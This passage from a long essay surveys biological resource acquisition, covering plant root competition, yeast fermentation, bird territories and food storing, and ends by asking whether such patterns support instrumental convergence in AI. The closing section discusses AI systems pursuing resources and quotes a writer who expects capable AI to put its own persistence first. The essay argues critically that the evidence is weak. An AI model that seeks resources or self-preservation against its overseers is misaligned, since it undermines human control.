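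A more recent case also suggests that the intake limit may be higher for short periods than the average of 2.36. Van Hooren, Rietjens and Plasqui (2026), in *Extreme energy expenditure during a 200 km three-day open-water swim*, followed a former Olympic champion who used about 14,700 kilocalories a day, or 6.17 times his estimated basal rate. This is below the three-day limit, which is about 7.5 by the equation above and about 9.5 by Van Hooren and colleagues' estimate. But he ate about 10,000 kilocalories a day, around four times his basal rate. He may not have absorbed all of it, and he may not have been able to keep eating that much for weeks.

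Over longer periods, people do seem to struggle to eat enough. *Maximal sustainable energy intake during transatlantic ocean rowing* reports that rowers could not eat enough to cover their energy use or maintain their muscle, and that three of the runners who crossed the United States lost 5% of their weight.

The human ceiling doesn't apply to all mammals. Some rodents burn energy at nearly seven times their basal rate in the cold, and other species seem to be limited by how fast they can get rid of heat. A limit on digestion restricts only how much food an animal can process, so it doesn't stop a red squirrel from storing more cones than it could eat in a month.

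## Competition without a brain: plant roots and yeast

A great tit's hunger and a cavefish's appetite depend on a brain that responds to food and fat. Plants and yeasts have no brain, and so no such drive, but they also compete for resources. Sometimes their competition leaves them all worse off, which biologists call a *tragedy of the commons*.

The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the term "tragedy of the commons" famous in 1968 with the example of herdsmen who share a pasture. Each herdsman gains by adding another animal, because he keeps all the proceeds and shares the damage to the grass with the others. They all add animals, and the pasture then supports them less well. *Evolutionary foundations of cooperation and group cohesion* (Frank, 2011) describes a biological version, in which individuals that outcompete their neighbours get a larger share of a local resource but reduce its long-term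 yield. *Eco-evolutionary games for harvesting self-renewing common resource* (2022) lists plants, insects, microbes and cancer cells among the populations in which this can happen. It calls the tragedy "collapsing" if the competitors destroy the resource completely and "component" if they destroy only part of it.

### Two plants in the same soil

A plant needs roots to take up water and nutrients, but it could have put the material in those roots into seeds. Mordechai Gersani and colleagues modelled this choice in 2001, and Cabal (2022), in *Root tragedy of the commons*, reconstructed their equations. A plant's net gain is

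*G* = (*u* / *x*) × *H* − *C*

where *u* is the amount of root the plant grows, *x* is the total amount of root in the soil, *H* is the total uptake of nutrients by all those roots, and *C* is what the plant spends on its own roots. As roots fill the soil, *H* rises more and more slowly, because new roots increasingly take up nutrients that other roots would have reached anyway.

With Cabal's numbers, a plant that has one pot to itself does best with 2.62 units of root. If two plants share two pots, each does better by growing more root. The table gives one plant's net gain, multiplied by 1,000 to avoid decimals.

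| | Neighbour grows 2.62 | Neighbour grows 3.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Plant grows 2.62 | 340 | 327 |
| Plant grows 3.02 | 347 | 333 |

Each plant gains from the larger root system whatever its neighbour does, so both end up with 333 when they could each have had 340, and they have less to put into seeds.

When only one plant grows the extra roots, it takes up about 73 more units of nutrients and uses 66 to grow them. The two plants together take up only about 61 more units, so the rest comes from the neighbour's share. Without it, the extra roots would not be worth growing. With ten plants sharing ten pots, each grows 3.40 units of root and its net gain falls to 313. Cabal reports larger losses, but they don't seem to follow from the equations.

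For this to happen, a plant only has to keep adding roots wherever they bring in more than they use. It doesn't have to detect its neighbour, let alone plan against it. Cabal points out that Hardin's herdsmen don't need to calculate anything either, since each only has to notice that another animal is profitable.

### Soybeans that shared their soil

Gersani, Brown and colleagues (2001), in *Tragedy of the commons as a result of root competition*, tested the model on soybeans in a greenhouse. "Owners" each had their own soil, while "sharers" grew in pairs with twice the space and nutrients, so the amount per plant was the same.

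The sharers grew 85% more root. They also produced less seed:

| | Owners | Sharers |
|---|---|---|
| Pods per plant | 8.70 | 7.66 |
| Seeds per pod | 1.87 | 1.72 |
| Weight of each seed | 0.205 g | 0.195 g |
| Seed per plant (the three figures multiplied) | 3.34 g | 2.57 g |

The sharers produced about 23% less seed. Both groups had the same total mass, so sharing changed how the plants divided their growth but not how much they grew.

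Gersani and colleagues concluded that a plant's roots respond as a coordinated whole. They expect a plant to grow roots first into empty soil, then into soil that a competitor of the same species occupies, and last into soil already full of its own roots. A new root there mostly takes nutrients from the plant's other roots instead of from a competitor.

The effect was much larger than in the model, where sharing raises root growth by 15% and lowers net gain by 2%. Cabal chose the model's numbers to reproduce the original paper's theoretical results, not to match soybeans, so the two effects needn't be the same size. Still, the difference means that the effect in soybeans could have another cause.

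### The neighbour or the pot

In 2007 Linda Hess and Hans de Kroon proposed that the extra root in plants that shared soil might have been a response to space. A plant that shared could send its roots through twice as much soil as a plant that had its own, and plants often grow more root in bigger pots even when they are alone.

Semchenko, Hutchings and John (2007), in *Challenging the tragedy of the commons in root competition*, added that substances released by a plant's own roots may inhibit root growth in a small pot. When they used activated carbon, which absorbs such substances, plants in partitioned pots performed better than plants growing with a competitor. They also suggested that plants may place their roots inefficiently in a large volume of shared soil. This could help explain why plants sharing soil produced fewer seeds, which a larger pot alone doesn't easily account for.

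Cabal defends the original design. The two pots together contain the same amount of soil whether the plants share them or not, and the owners are meant to show how much root makes the best use of it. If sharers grow more root than that, they are overinvesting. He also objects to giving sharers extra nutrients to replace what their neighbours remove, because this depletion causes the tragedy in the model. His defence works only if owners grow the best amount of root for their pots. If their own secretions limit their root growth, as Semchenko and colleagues suggest, owners may grow too little root, and the comparison would exaggerate the sharers' excess.

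In *No neighbour-induced increase in root growth of soybean and sunflower*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) tried to remove the problem by giving every plant the same space. They divided nine-litre pots in half and grew one plant on each side. The divider was either a plastic film that let nothing through or a fine mesh that stopped roots but let water and dissolved nutrients pass. The soybeans produced the same amount of root and seed with either divider. Sunflowers with a neighbour behind the mesh were smaller overall and, if anything, had less root.

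Cabal objects that, in this design, two similar plants deplete both halves of the pot equally, so no difference in concentration drives nutrients through the mesh. Each plant then has much the same soil as it would behind plastic. On this view, the experiment tests whether soybeans respond to chemicals from a neighbour's roots, and it found that they don't. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that nutrients may have moved too slowly for the plants to share them fully.

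The two soybean results are therefore compatible. A soybean may grow more root because a neighbour has depleted the soil, without responding to the neighbour itself. But other soybean experiments complicate this. Murphy and Dudley found that soybeans with root neighbours grew more and did not put a smaller share of their growth into reproduction. In *Belowground competition increases root allocation in agreement with game-theoretical predictions*, Kopp and colleagues (2025) used dividers and varied the distance between plants from 3 to 24 centimetres. Soybeans that competed both above and below ground put a larger share of their growth into roots and grew less in total. Competition above ground alone had stronger effects and reduced both shoots and roots. Soybeans can overinvest in roots, but it remains uncertain how much of Gersani and colleagues' 85% came from competition.

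### Peppers and the distance from the stem

The early models treated all roots alike, but a plant uses more energy to build a long root and move water and nutrients along it. Ciro Cabal and colleagues included this in a model in 2020. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each patch of soil supplies 12 units to a plant growing alone. A root uses 4 units in a patch near the stem and 9 in a distant one, so the plant should grow roots in both. If a neighbour takes half the nutrients from each patch, the near root still brings in more than it uses (6 against 4), but the distant one doesn't (6 against 9).

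The full model predicts that plants with neighbours grow more roots close to the stem and fewer farther out. Whether this raises or lowers the total depends on how far apart the plants are. Cabal explained to Giaimo (2020), in *Competitive roots*, that this is why earlier experiments that seemed to contradict each other could all be right.

Cabal and colleagues tested the prediction by growing sweet peppers alone or in pairs about ten centimetres apart. They injected the plants with dyes of different colours to tell their roots apart. The paired peppers grew more roots near their own stems and extended them less far sideways, as the model predicted. But Princeton University's *How plants compete for underground real estate affects climate change* reports that the paired peppers had the same total root mass as solitary ones and produced as many seeds, so their competition caused no measurable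 tragedy of the commons.

They also didn't follow the model's cooperative solution, in which plants arrange their roots to get the most nutrients for the least total investment. Jochen Schenk, a plant biologist who was not involved, told Giaimo that the model was an excellent baseline but that one test on one species couldn't show what plants do in general.

Other species behave differently. Belter and Cahill (2015), in *Disentangling root system responses to neighbours*, observed 20 species, whose roots ranged from avoiding neighbours to gathering near them. Some species changed where they grew their roots, and some grew smaller root systems. In *Belowground plant competition*, pea plants put a larger share of their growth into roots when they had large or numerous grass neighbours, but the direction their roots grew depended on the location of both neighbours and nutrients. When nutrients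 were in patches, the roots grew towards the patches regardless of the size or number of neighbours.

Some plants may also respond directly to signs of a competitor, before it has taken much from the soil. *Early Root Overproduction Not Triggered by Nutrients Decisive for Competitive Success Belowground* reports that plantain, a common meadow herb, grew three times as much root length alongside fescue grass as expected from its growth among other plantains. It had already done so by the first count, four weeks after planting, when the soil still held plenty of nitrate.

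The problem matters to farmers, because a field full of strong competitors may yield less than a field of weaker ones. *Mixing varieties mitigates early root competition in wheat* compared 36 varieties of durum wheat grown in pure stands and in 54 two-variety mixtures. Where water and nutrients were limited, the mixtures produced less early growth than expected from the same varieties in pure stands. The study attributes this to weaker competition, because varieties with large root systems no longer faced equally strong neighbours and grew less in response. It measured only early growth, so it can't show whether the mixtures would have produced more grain.

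### Trees and light

Tree trunks are probably the most visible result of the same contest. A trunk captures hardly any light, but it lifts the leaves above those of other trees. The University of Texas at Austin's *Competitive games among plants* explains that when one tree grows tall, its neighbours have to do the same to get an equal share of light. If every tree in a forest were half as tall, the forest would receive the same sunlight, and the trees could make seeds with much of the material that now goes into wood. But if only one tree stayed short, its neighbours would shade it.

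Cabal distinguishes tall growth from the root tragedy in his model. Roots there respond to the state of the soil during the plant's life, while tall growth is largely an inherited trait that earlier competition favoured, so a tree planted alone in a field still grows a trunk.

### Fast and efficient yeast

Yeast cells in the same sugar solution share it even more completely than plants share soil. They break down glucose to make ATP, the molecule that powers most work inside a cell. With oxygen, a cell can respire, which yields about 32 ATP per glucose molecule. It can also ferment glucose into alcohol, which yields only 2. According to *Food environments select microorganisms based on selfish energetic behavior*, brewer's yeast ferments even when it has oxygen, because plentiful glucose suppresses respiration.

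Fermentation makes less ATP from each unit of sugar than respiration does, but it can make it much faster. Pfeiffer, Schuster and Bonhoeffer (2001), in *Cooperation and competition in the evolution of ATP-producing pathways*, argued that cells face a trade-off between how fast they make ATP and how much they make from each unit of food. Slow, efficient use of sugar leaves more for other cells, so they describe it as a form of cooperation, referring only to its effect on those cells.

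Suppose that a respiring cell uses one glucose molecule a second and makes 32 ATP, while a fermenting cell uses 20 and makes 40. Real cells use far more, often combine both pathways and divide as they feed, but the logic is the same. Here 100 cells share 100,000 glucose molecules:

| | Food lasts | ATP per respiring cell | ATP per fermenting cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respire | 1,000 s | 32,000 | |
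| One ferments | 840 s | 26,900 | 33,600 |
| All ferment | 50 s | | 2,000 |

A single fermenting yeast cell among respiring ones gets more energy than it would by respiring, and 25% more than the cells around it, so its descendants should spread. Once they have replaced the respiring cells, each cell gets only a sixteenth of the energy it would get if they all respired.

The result changes in small, separate groups. If ten cells share 10,000 glucose molecules and one ferments, the food lasts 345 seconds. The fermenting cell makes about 13,800 ATP, which is 25% more than each of its neighbours makes but less than half the 32,000 it would have made by respiring. A group of only respiring cells makes nearly three times as much total ATP as the mixed group. If cells mostly live among their own descendants, efficient groups can send out many more offspring, even though fermenting cells outcompete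 respiring cells within every mixed group.

Pfeiffer and colleagues similarly concluded that efficient use can evolve where populations are divided in space. Frank makes the general point that restraint can evolve when the members of a group tend to behave alike, as relatives do. A simple model puts a number on this. Let each individual compete at a level *z* between 0 and 1, and let its success be

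(*z* / *m*) × (1 − *m*)

where *m* is the average level in its group. The first part is the individual's share and the second is how much of the resource survives the competition. If *r* is the relatedness between members of the group, selection favours *z* = 1 − *r*. Unrelated competitors destroy everything, groups with a relatedness of one half preserve half, and identical clones don't waste anything on competition.

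Cabal argues that plants can avoid the root tragedy only if they gather complex information about their neighbours, including how much their neighbours' roots are taking up. This may be true of a plant that adjusts its roots to its particular neighbours. But selection can also favour restraint in organisms that gather no such information, as long as the cells or plants around them are usually close relatives.

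### When efficient strains persist

Craig MacLean and Ivana Gudelj tested the conflict in 2006 by growing two strains of yeast together. The strains were genetically alike except that one used glucose quickly and wastefully and the other used it slowly and efficiently. Depending on how the environment varied in space and time, either one strain displaced the other or the two coexisted, so fast use of a shared resource doesn't always eliminate slower, more efficient use. They traced both outcomes to the trade-off between rate and efficiency, and found that this trade-off is affected by substances that cells produce partway through breaking down sugar.

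Differences among natural and industrial strains suggest that the conflict may also be less common than the theory implies. *"Ant" and "Grasshopper" Life-History Strategies in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* found that yeast in weak glucose solutions (0.25% and 1%) produced less new material per unit of sugar when it used the sugar faster, with a correlation of −0.74. When the researchers included results from a rich solution, the trade-off disappeared. *Niche-driven evolution of metabolic and life-history strategies in natural and domesticated populations* did not detect it in 15% glucose either, where the yeast mostly fermented. It also found that fast and efficient strains tend to live in different habitats, so they may seldom compete.

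Yeast cells can also feed on sugar that other cells have broken down. To use table sugar, most strains release an enzyme called invertase, which splits it into glucose and fructose outside the cell. About a tenth of strains don't make the enzyme but still take up the glucose, as Meadows (2010) explains in *The Upside of Slackers*. MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010), in *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, found that a mixture of the two types can grow better than invertase producers alone. One likely reason is that yeast uses glucose less efficiently when glucose is abundant, so a mixture, which releases it more slowly, wastes less.

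### Reserves in leaves and cells

Plants and yeast also store food. Thale cress, a small weed that biologists often study, turns part of the sugar it makes by day into starch in its leaves. At night it breaks the starch down at a steady rate that uses up most of it by dawn, much as a small bird uses its fat. Mutants that can't make starch grow about as well as normal plants in constant light, but much more slowly when the nights are dark.

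When a leaf stores sugar as starch at noon, the plant can't use that sugar in the afternoon to grow another leaf, which would have captured light the next day. Storing too much starch therefore slows growth, but so does storing too little, because the plant runs out before morning.

Yeast stores glucose as *glycogen*, a branched chain of glucose units, and builds up more of it as food runs low. Storing a glucose molecule and retrieving it later uses about one more ATP than breaking it down at once. That is about 3% of the 32 ATP a cell can get from the molecule by respiration, but half of the 2 ATP it can get by fermentation. The delay may matter more than the lost ATP, because rivals can use their sugar to divide while the storing cell keeps some of its own in reserve.

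However, storage has an advantage in a shared solution, because other cells can take up any sugar left outside. Glycogen inside a cell is much harder to steal than cones in a squirrel's midden. A yeast cell may therefore benefit from taking up sugar before it can use it.

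## What the cases share and how common the behaviours are

A yeast cell that stores glycogen and a chimpanzee on patrol have little in common except that both will die without energy. The seven cases differ widely in how organisms use what they acquire and in what makes them stop:

| Organisms | What they acquire | What they use it for | What stops them | Measured link to survival or offspring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
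| Great tits and starlings | Insects | Feeding themselves or their young | A better rate of feeding elsewhere | None, only feeding |
| Sunbirds and hummingbirds | Control of flowers | A day's energy, or fuel for migration | Chases that use more energy than they save | None, only energy, nectar and weight |
| Chimpanzees | Forest with fruit trees | Food, and perhaps safety for infants | Probably neighbours too numerous to attack safely | More births and fewer infant deaths after an expansion |
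| Red squirrels, chickadees and jays | Cones, seeds and nuts | Winter food and breeding | Probably danger while gathering, and the small benefit of extra food | Better winter survival in squirrels with more cones |
| Honeybees | Nectar and pollen | Winter food, rearing young and swarming | A set point for pollen, and probably a full comb for honey | Fewer young in colonies bred to store more pollen |
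| Small birds and cavefish | Body fat | Surviving cold nights and food shortages | Appetite, which seems to suit the local danger and food supply | Less weight loss in fasting cavefish, but no count of deaths or young |
| Plants and yeast | Nutrients, light and sugar | Growth and reproduction | Roots that use more than they bring in, or sugar running out | Less seed in soybeans that shared soil |

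Researchers measured survival or offspring in four of these cases. Acquiring more was associated with better outcomes in chimpanzees and squirrels, but with worse outcomes in soybeans and honeybees.

All these organisms need energy, but a territory or a food store is useful only under certain conditions. Sunbirds mostly stopped defending flowers when nectar was plentiful everywhere, and chimpanzees have no need to store fruit. These cases also make territories and food stores seem too common, since biologists who want to study a behaviour choose species that show it. Broader surveys give a better idea of how many species have them.

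### How many birds defend territories

Tobias and colleagues (2016), in *Territoriality, Social Bonds, and the Evolution of Communal Signaling in Birds*, classified 10,328 species, about 99% of all living bird species. They suspected that pairs and groups of some species sing together because they jointly defend a territory. They counted 3,096 species that defend a territory all year, which is 30% of the full list, or 34% of the 9,230 species that had enough data for their broadest analysis.

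Most bird species seem to defend a territory for at least part of the year. But a breeding territory may protect only a nest or a mate, as in Brandt's cormorants. The figure for year-round territories is a better guide to how many species defend food, although it leaves out birds that do so only briefly, such as a rufous hummingbird that guards a meadow for a week in August.

To test whether birds were defending an area, the researchers often played recorded song and watched for an aggressive response. They did not classify a species as territorial all year if it stayed in one place but ignored rivals for part of the year. For poorly known species, they relied partly on what close relatives do, and they expect some of their classifications to be wrong.

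Year-round territories are much more common in the tropics. In *Song playbacks demonstrate slower evolution of song discrimination in birds from Amazonia*, two thirds of the Amazonian species studied held territories all year, while 93% of the high-latitude species set up territories each year, often briefly. Close relatives show the same difference. House wrens defend territories all year in the tropics but only seasonally in the temperate zone.

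Tobias and colleagues suggest that tropical land is worth defending for longer because it provides food all year. Tropical birds also live longer, so vacant territories are scarce and a bird that gives one up may not find another. Both reasons fit Brown's idea of economic defendability.

Individuals of one species can also differ in whether they defend territories, so describing a whole species as territorial or not hides some of the variation. Brumm, de Framond and Goymann (2023), in *Territorial behaviour of thrush nightingales outside the breeding season*, found that only some males of this migratory songbird defended territories in their East African winter quarters. Males that had developed their full song kept out others with full song but tolerated those still practising.

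### How many animals store food

Far fewer kinds of birds store food. Sherry's review of food storing in tits lists nine groups in which at least some species do: tits, woodpeckers, nuthatches, crows and jays, birds of prey, shrikes, bellmagpies, bowerbirds and some flycatchers. Birds of prey include several families, so the number of families is a little higher. Tobias and colleagues list 225 bird families, so biologists have probably recorded food storing in fewer than one family in ten.

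The crow family is an extreme case. Daw, Beheim and Wascher (2025), in *Evolutionary drivers of caching behaviour in corvids*, looked for records of 128 species and found information on 63. Of these, 60 store food and three never or only rarely do. The share for the whole family is 47% if none of the other 65 species stores food and 98% if they all do. Observers are more likely to report a bird hiding food than a bird not hiding it, so 60 out of 63 probably overstates how common the behaviour is.

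These 60 species also store food in quite different ways. Daw and colleagues classified 21 as specialists, which mainly store seeds and nuts in season and recover them much later. Clark's nutcracker, a North American specialist, hides between 20,000 and more than 100,000 seeds each autumn. Another 34 species store many kinds of food for short periods all year, and there was too little information to classify the other five.

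Daw and colleagues found no specialists in the Southern Hemisphere. Specialists tended to be smaller and to live farther from the equator than the species that store food briefly. The size difference makes sense because small birds need more food for their weight and so have more trouble with a long shortage. Acorn woodpeckers also store considerably less in Central and South America than in North America. Reed College's *Phylogeny*, which summarises a 1984 review, suggests that storing may be rarer in the tropics because food spoils faster in the heat and damp.

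Even in cold places, some small birds survive the winter without storing food. Most species of tits store food, often in small groups that defend a large winter territory around their stores. But according to *Food hoarders and non-hoarders in Paridae*, great tits, blue tits and their close relatives do not. They eat a wider range of foods and have adapted well to gardens and parks.

Rodents are the main group of mammals that store food. Mahoney and Pasch, in *Evolutionary lability of food caching behaviour in mammals*, note that most research covers only some rodents, which makes it hard to estimate what share of all mammals store food. According to *The Individual Division of Food Hoarding in Autumn Brandt’s Voles (Lasiopodomys brandtii)*, mammals that don't store food can migrate, live on body fat, hibernate or steal from those that do.

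Reserves inside the body are probably much more common than hoards. Great tits, cavefish, thale cress and yeast all have them.

### Why relatives are not separate evidence

Related species that store food may have inherited the behaviour from a common ancestor. If 60 species of crows and jays all inherited it from one ancestor, storing evolved only once among them. The 60 species still provide some evidence that storing is useful, because selection could have removed it in any of them, but much less than 60 unrelated species would.

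This seems to be roughly what happened in the crow family. Daw and colleagues used a family tree of the species to estimate a 69% probability that their common ancestor was a specialist and a 31% probability that it stored food more briefly, which leaves almost no chance that it did not store food. The near-zero figure is less certain than it looks, because the analysis included only three species that don't store food and left out all species without records. An earlier study also concluded that the ancestor stored food, but only moderately. Since that ancestor lived, birds in different branches of the family have independently become specialists or taken up brief storing.

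Ignoring ancestry can also make a condition look more important than it is. Many antbirds, for example, sing together and live in the tropics, but they may do both because their ancestors did. Tobias and colleagues' first analysis allowed for ancestry only by grouping species into orders, families and genera. It found that species were more likely to sing together at certain latitudes and where temperatures varied less over the year. When the researchers used a detailed family tree, with fewer species, both relationships disappeared, but the relationship between singing together and holding territories year-round remained.

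Counting separate origins is therefore more informative than counting species. According to a grant summary on Grantome, a database of research awards, seed storing apparently developed independently in tits, nuthatches and the crow family. Reed College reports that storing has also evolved in mammals and in the group of insects that includes bees, wasps and ants. In these insects it developed from gathering food for their young. This gives at least five origins. Daw and colleagues also cite reports of food storing in orb-web spiders and a fiddler crab, which would make seven. The true number is probably higher, because birds such as woodpeckers and shrikes may also have started storing food independently.

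Biologists have less evidence about how often territorial behaviour evolved. Tobias and colleagues did not reconstruct ancestral behaviour, so their study does not count its origins. The differences among house wrens suggest that how long birds defend a territory can change quite easily, and year-round defence probably evolved many times.

All known organisms inherited much of their basic chemistry, including the use of ATP, from a common ancestor, so even their need for energy isn't separate evidence from each species. But the need doesn't depend on that shared ancestry, because growth, repair and movement all require energy that can do work.

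### Does selection favour using more energy?

Some biologists have gone further and proposed that selection generally favours a greater flow of energy. The best-known version is Alfred Lotka's, in *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution* (1922), which concerns the total energy that passes through all living things together. If some sunlight or food is unused, an organism that can use it will multiply, and the total flow will rise.

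Lotka argued that the flow of energy through living things can rise even if their total mass can't. He calculated that American crops provided enough energy each year for about 105 million people. If farmers could grow crops twice as fast and harvest them twice a year, the same fields could support 210 million people without holding more plants at any one time. He concluded that selection tends to make the total flow as large as the constraints allow.

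Lotka qualified this by noting that selection can only work with the variants that arise, so evolution need not reach the maximum. He added that where the supply of energy is limited, the advantage goes to the organism that uses it most economically. He also acknowledged that he had not established what counts as a constraint. This makes the principle hard to test, since a supporter can attribute any flow below the maximum to another constraint.

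Later writers made stronger claims. Van Valen, for example, wrote in *Evolution as a zero sum game for energy* (1980) that every organism strives for as much of a limited energy supply as it can get. That claim doesn't fit a golden-winged sunbird that rests once it has its day's food, or a honeybee colony that collects less pollen when it has plenty.

Bettencourt argues in *Maximum Power as a Physical Principle of Evolution* that Lotka's idea must be true because it follows from the laws of physics. Physics does require every organism to obtain energy that can do work, which is what Lotka meant by available energy, according to *What did Lotka really say?*. But, as with Hall's claim about maximum accumulation, it doesn't follow that an organism that obtains more of this energy will leave more descendants.

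### Living on very little

Sloths eat leaves, which contain little usable energy and take a long time to digest. They manage on this diet because they move slowly and have unusually low metabolic rates for mammals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monkey takes in 100 units of energy a day and uses 95 to stay alive, while a sloth takes in 40 and uses 30. The sloth has 10 units left for growth and reproduction, while the monkey has 5. Selection can therefore favour taking in less energy if the animal's energy use falls by even more.

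A dormant seed takes in no energy. Suppose that each desert plant seed that sprouts produces ten new seeds in a wet year and none in a dry one. If 100 seeds all sprout in a wet year, they produce 1,000, but if those all sprout in the dry year that follows, none are left. If only half the seeds sprout each year and the rest survive in the soil, there are 550 seeds after the wet year and 275 after the dry one. The plants capture less sunlight in the wet year when half the seeds stay dormant, but some seeds survive the dry year and can sprout later.

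Adult mayflies don't eat. A young mayfly typically feeds underwater for months, then grows wings and lives for a few hours or days, in which it has to mate and, if it is female, lay eggs. With so little time left, eating would probably delay mating more than help it. Mayflies are one of the oldest groups of winged insects, so this life cycle has worked well enough for the group to survive.

These organisms are clear counterexamples to the claim that each organism takes in as much energy as it can, but they are compatible with Lotka's own principle, which allows for economy and concerns the total flow of energy. Sloths use energy from leaves that many other mammals can't live on, and dormant seeds let a plant use sunlight in later wet years. Because the principle is compatible with sloths, seeds and mayflies, we can't use it to work out how much energy any particular organism should try to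 obtain.

### Equal fitness with different energy budgets

A large tree uses vastly more energy than a bacterium, yet both kinds of organism have persisted for a very long time. Brown, Hall and Sibly (2018), in *Equal fitness paradigm explained by a trade-off between generation time and energy*, tried to explain this by measuring fitness as the energy that an organism passes on to surviving offspring, per gram of its own body, in one generation. They calculated it as

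*E* = *G* × *B* × *Q* × *F*

where *G* is the generation time in years, *B* is the mass of new tissue produced each year per gram of body, *Q* is the energy in a gram of tissue, and *F* is the fraction of that tissue in offspring that survive to breed. *B* includes the offspring's own growth as well as the eggs, milk or other food that their parents provide.

Brown and colleagues used data on organisms ranging from microbes to whales and trees. Larger organisms had longer generations (*G*) but produced less tissue per gram each year (*B*), and the two trends almost exactly cancelled out. With *M* as dry body mass in grams, *G* was about 3.0 × *M*^0.25 and *B* about 2.54 × *M*^−0.25. The table applies these formulas to animals roughly as heavy as a small hummingbird and a chimpanzee, though the figures for those species may differ.

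| | Dry mass of 1 g | Dry mass of 10,000 g |
|---|---|---|
| Generation time | 3 years | 30 years |
| New tissue per gram of body each year | 2.54 g | 0.254 g |
| New tissue per gram of body each generation | 7.6 g | 7.6 g |
| Amount in offspring that survive to breed (13%) | 1 g | 1 g |

A gram of dry tissue contains about 22.4 kilojoules in any species, so both animals pass on about that much energy per gram in a generation.

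However, the equality is largely built into the method. Brown and colleagues assumed that populations are stable, so each parent leaves on average one offspring that survives to breed. They acknowledged that all species must then be equally fit by definition. They also obtained the figure of 13% by assuming that *E* was 22.4. *Universal Rules of Life*, a later review by supporters of the idea, concedes that it "may seem tautological".

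*F* appears to vary little with size, which is the more informative result. In a stable population, *G* × *B* × *F* has to equal 1, and *G* × *B* stayed about the same across body sizes, so *F* should too. Brown and colleagues separately estimated *F* at about 15% for sockeye salmon and 50% for a microbe that divides in two. That difference is small compared with the range of body sizes, though two examples can't establish how *F* varies in general.

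Glazier (2026), in *Are All Species Created Equal?*, disputes both the measure and the data. The data on generation time and production came from different sets of species, and some of the generation times look too long. Many small birds and mammals are given generation times of more than ten years, often longer than their expected lifespans.

When Glazier used the same species for both quantities, lifetime production per gram fell with body mass. His equations imply that a bird 1,000 times as heavy as another produces about 40% as much per gram over its lifetime. For mammals, the figure is about 53%. Lifetime production per gram also differed by a factor of 100 or more between species of similar size. But most of Glazier's figures are well above the one gram per gram that a stable population needs, so they probably include many young that die before breeding, or overestimate how long the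 parents live. The figures are good evidence that production varies between species, but weaker evidence of how many descendants each species leaves.

Glazier's objection about timing is stronger. A deer and a deer mouse may each replace themselves exactly over a lifetime, but the mouse matures much sooner, so mice can multiply far faster if food suddenly becomes plentiful. Measuring energy per generation leaves out this advantage.

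Despite these problems, the comparison shows that a large energy intake doesn't by itself make a species fitter. Brown and colleagues estimate that a mammal turns only about 4.5% of the energy it absorbs into new tissue, and that about 0.6% ends up in offspring that survive to breed. Farmers have raised the share that becomes new tissue to 33–50% in factory-farmed chickens, pigs and other livestock, partly by breeding animals that put less energy into traits they would need in the wild.

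But an individual can still benefit from extra energy even if its species is no fitter than any other. Brown and colleagues expect selection to favour individuals that pass on more than 22.4 kilojoules per gram, until their population reaches a limit or competitors catch up. The Ngogo chimpanzee community, which grew after it gained land and later split, may be an example.

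## Does the pattern show instrumental convergence or only selection for reproduction?

An individual that obtains extra energy can often leave more descendants, whether it is a chimpanzee or a yeast cell. Someone who already suspects that nearly every agent will seek resources could take this as confirmation. The argument would go as follows:

1. Organisms in very different lineages acquire energy and materials, and many also defend space or build up reserves.
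2. These organisms have very different goals.
3. If resources helped with only a few goals, organisms with such different goals would not all acquire them.
4. So resources probably help with a wide range of goals, and agents with those goals tend to pursue them.
5. Agents that did not evolve, such as AI systems, are therefore likely to pursue resources too.

The biology supports the first step well, although territories and food stores are often not worth having. The second step is much less secure.

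Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article from a website about mathematics and AI alignment, describes a similar inference by an explorer who lands on a distant planet and finds a structure of huge metal pipes and superconducting cables. Without knowing what the structure is for, she can guess that something intelligent built it, because moving materials and energy efficiently would help with so many projects. She assumes convergence, whereas the argument from biology infers it from the means that organisms share. That inference works only if we know that the organisms had different goals.

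### One criterion in many environments

Suppose we stop a thousand people on the roads into a city and find that nearly all of them are carrying water. They came from different villages over different terrain, so we learn that water helps people walk to that city from almost anywhere, but we learn much less about what people need to go somewhere else or stay at home.

If the pattern shows only selection for reproduction, organisms are like these walkers. Selection favoured the ancestors of hummingbirds and soybeans by the same criterion, how much they contributed to later generations. The species in the sample therefore live in very different environments but have almost the same final goal, and much the same would be true of a thousand more species.

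The writer Jamie Freestone holds an extreme version of this view. He argues that self-perpetuation is the only goal in nature and that an organism's other apparent goals derive from it, because whatever fails to perpetuate itself disappears. One of his examples is a bacterium that lives in the light organ of the Hawaiian bobtail squid. It glows only where a chemical signal is concentrated enough to indicate that many others are nearby, as they are inside the squid. The squid feeds the bacterium sugar, and the bacterium's light hides the squid from predators below. Freestone regards this arrangement as a way for both to perpetuate themselves, and he expects any capable AI system to put its own persistence first too.

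The things we find around us are, almost by definition, the ones that have lasted, but that doesn't mean each of them has lasting as its goal. When a honeybee worker dies defending her nest, her relatives may still spread copies of her genes. Fitness is therefore a better candidate than survival for the single criterion of selection, and the objection to the argument from biology requires only that.

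We can put rough numbers on how much the objection matters. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the pattern in step 1 has a probability of 0.95 if convergence is true. If convergence is false, selection for reproduction would probably still produce the pattern, so give it a probability of 0.90. Someone who began with even odds should then believe in convergence with a probability of

(0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.5) = 0.514

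or about 51%. The pattern was likely either way, so observing it changes very little. If the pattern had a probability of only 0.10 without convergence, the same observation would have raised 50% to about 90%.

More cases add less evidence for convergence than their number suggests, because they aren't independent. Suppose each observation had a probability of 0.95 with convergence and 0.90 without it. Seven independent cases would then raise the probability of convergence from 50% to 59%, and fifty would raise it to 94%. But the 0.90 mostly reflects uncertainty about whether selection generally favours acquiring resources. Once we have learned that it does in squirrels and sunbirds, we should expect it in jays as well, with or without convergence. Even where food storing evolved independently several times, selection for reproduction favoured it each time.

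### What animals themselves want

A great tit wants to eat caterpillars, not to maximise its fitness. A male dung fly wants to mate, and a worker bee gathers nectar for a colony in which she will normally have no offspring. A defender of the instrumental convergence argument can reply that these are the organisms' real goals, and that they differ a good deal.

The trouble with this reply is that selection also gave animals their drives to acquire things. A hungry tit simply wants food, without having a further end in mind. Instrumental convergence concerns agents that pursue something because it helps with a goal, but an animal whose drive for food was installed directly by selection can pursue food without connecting it to any other goal.

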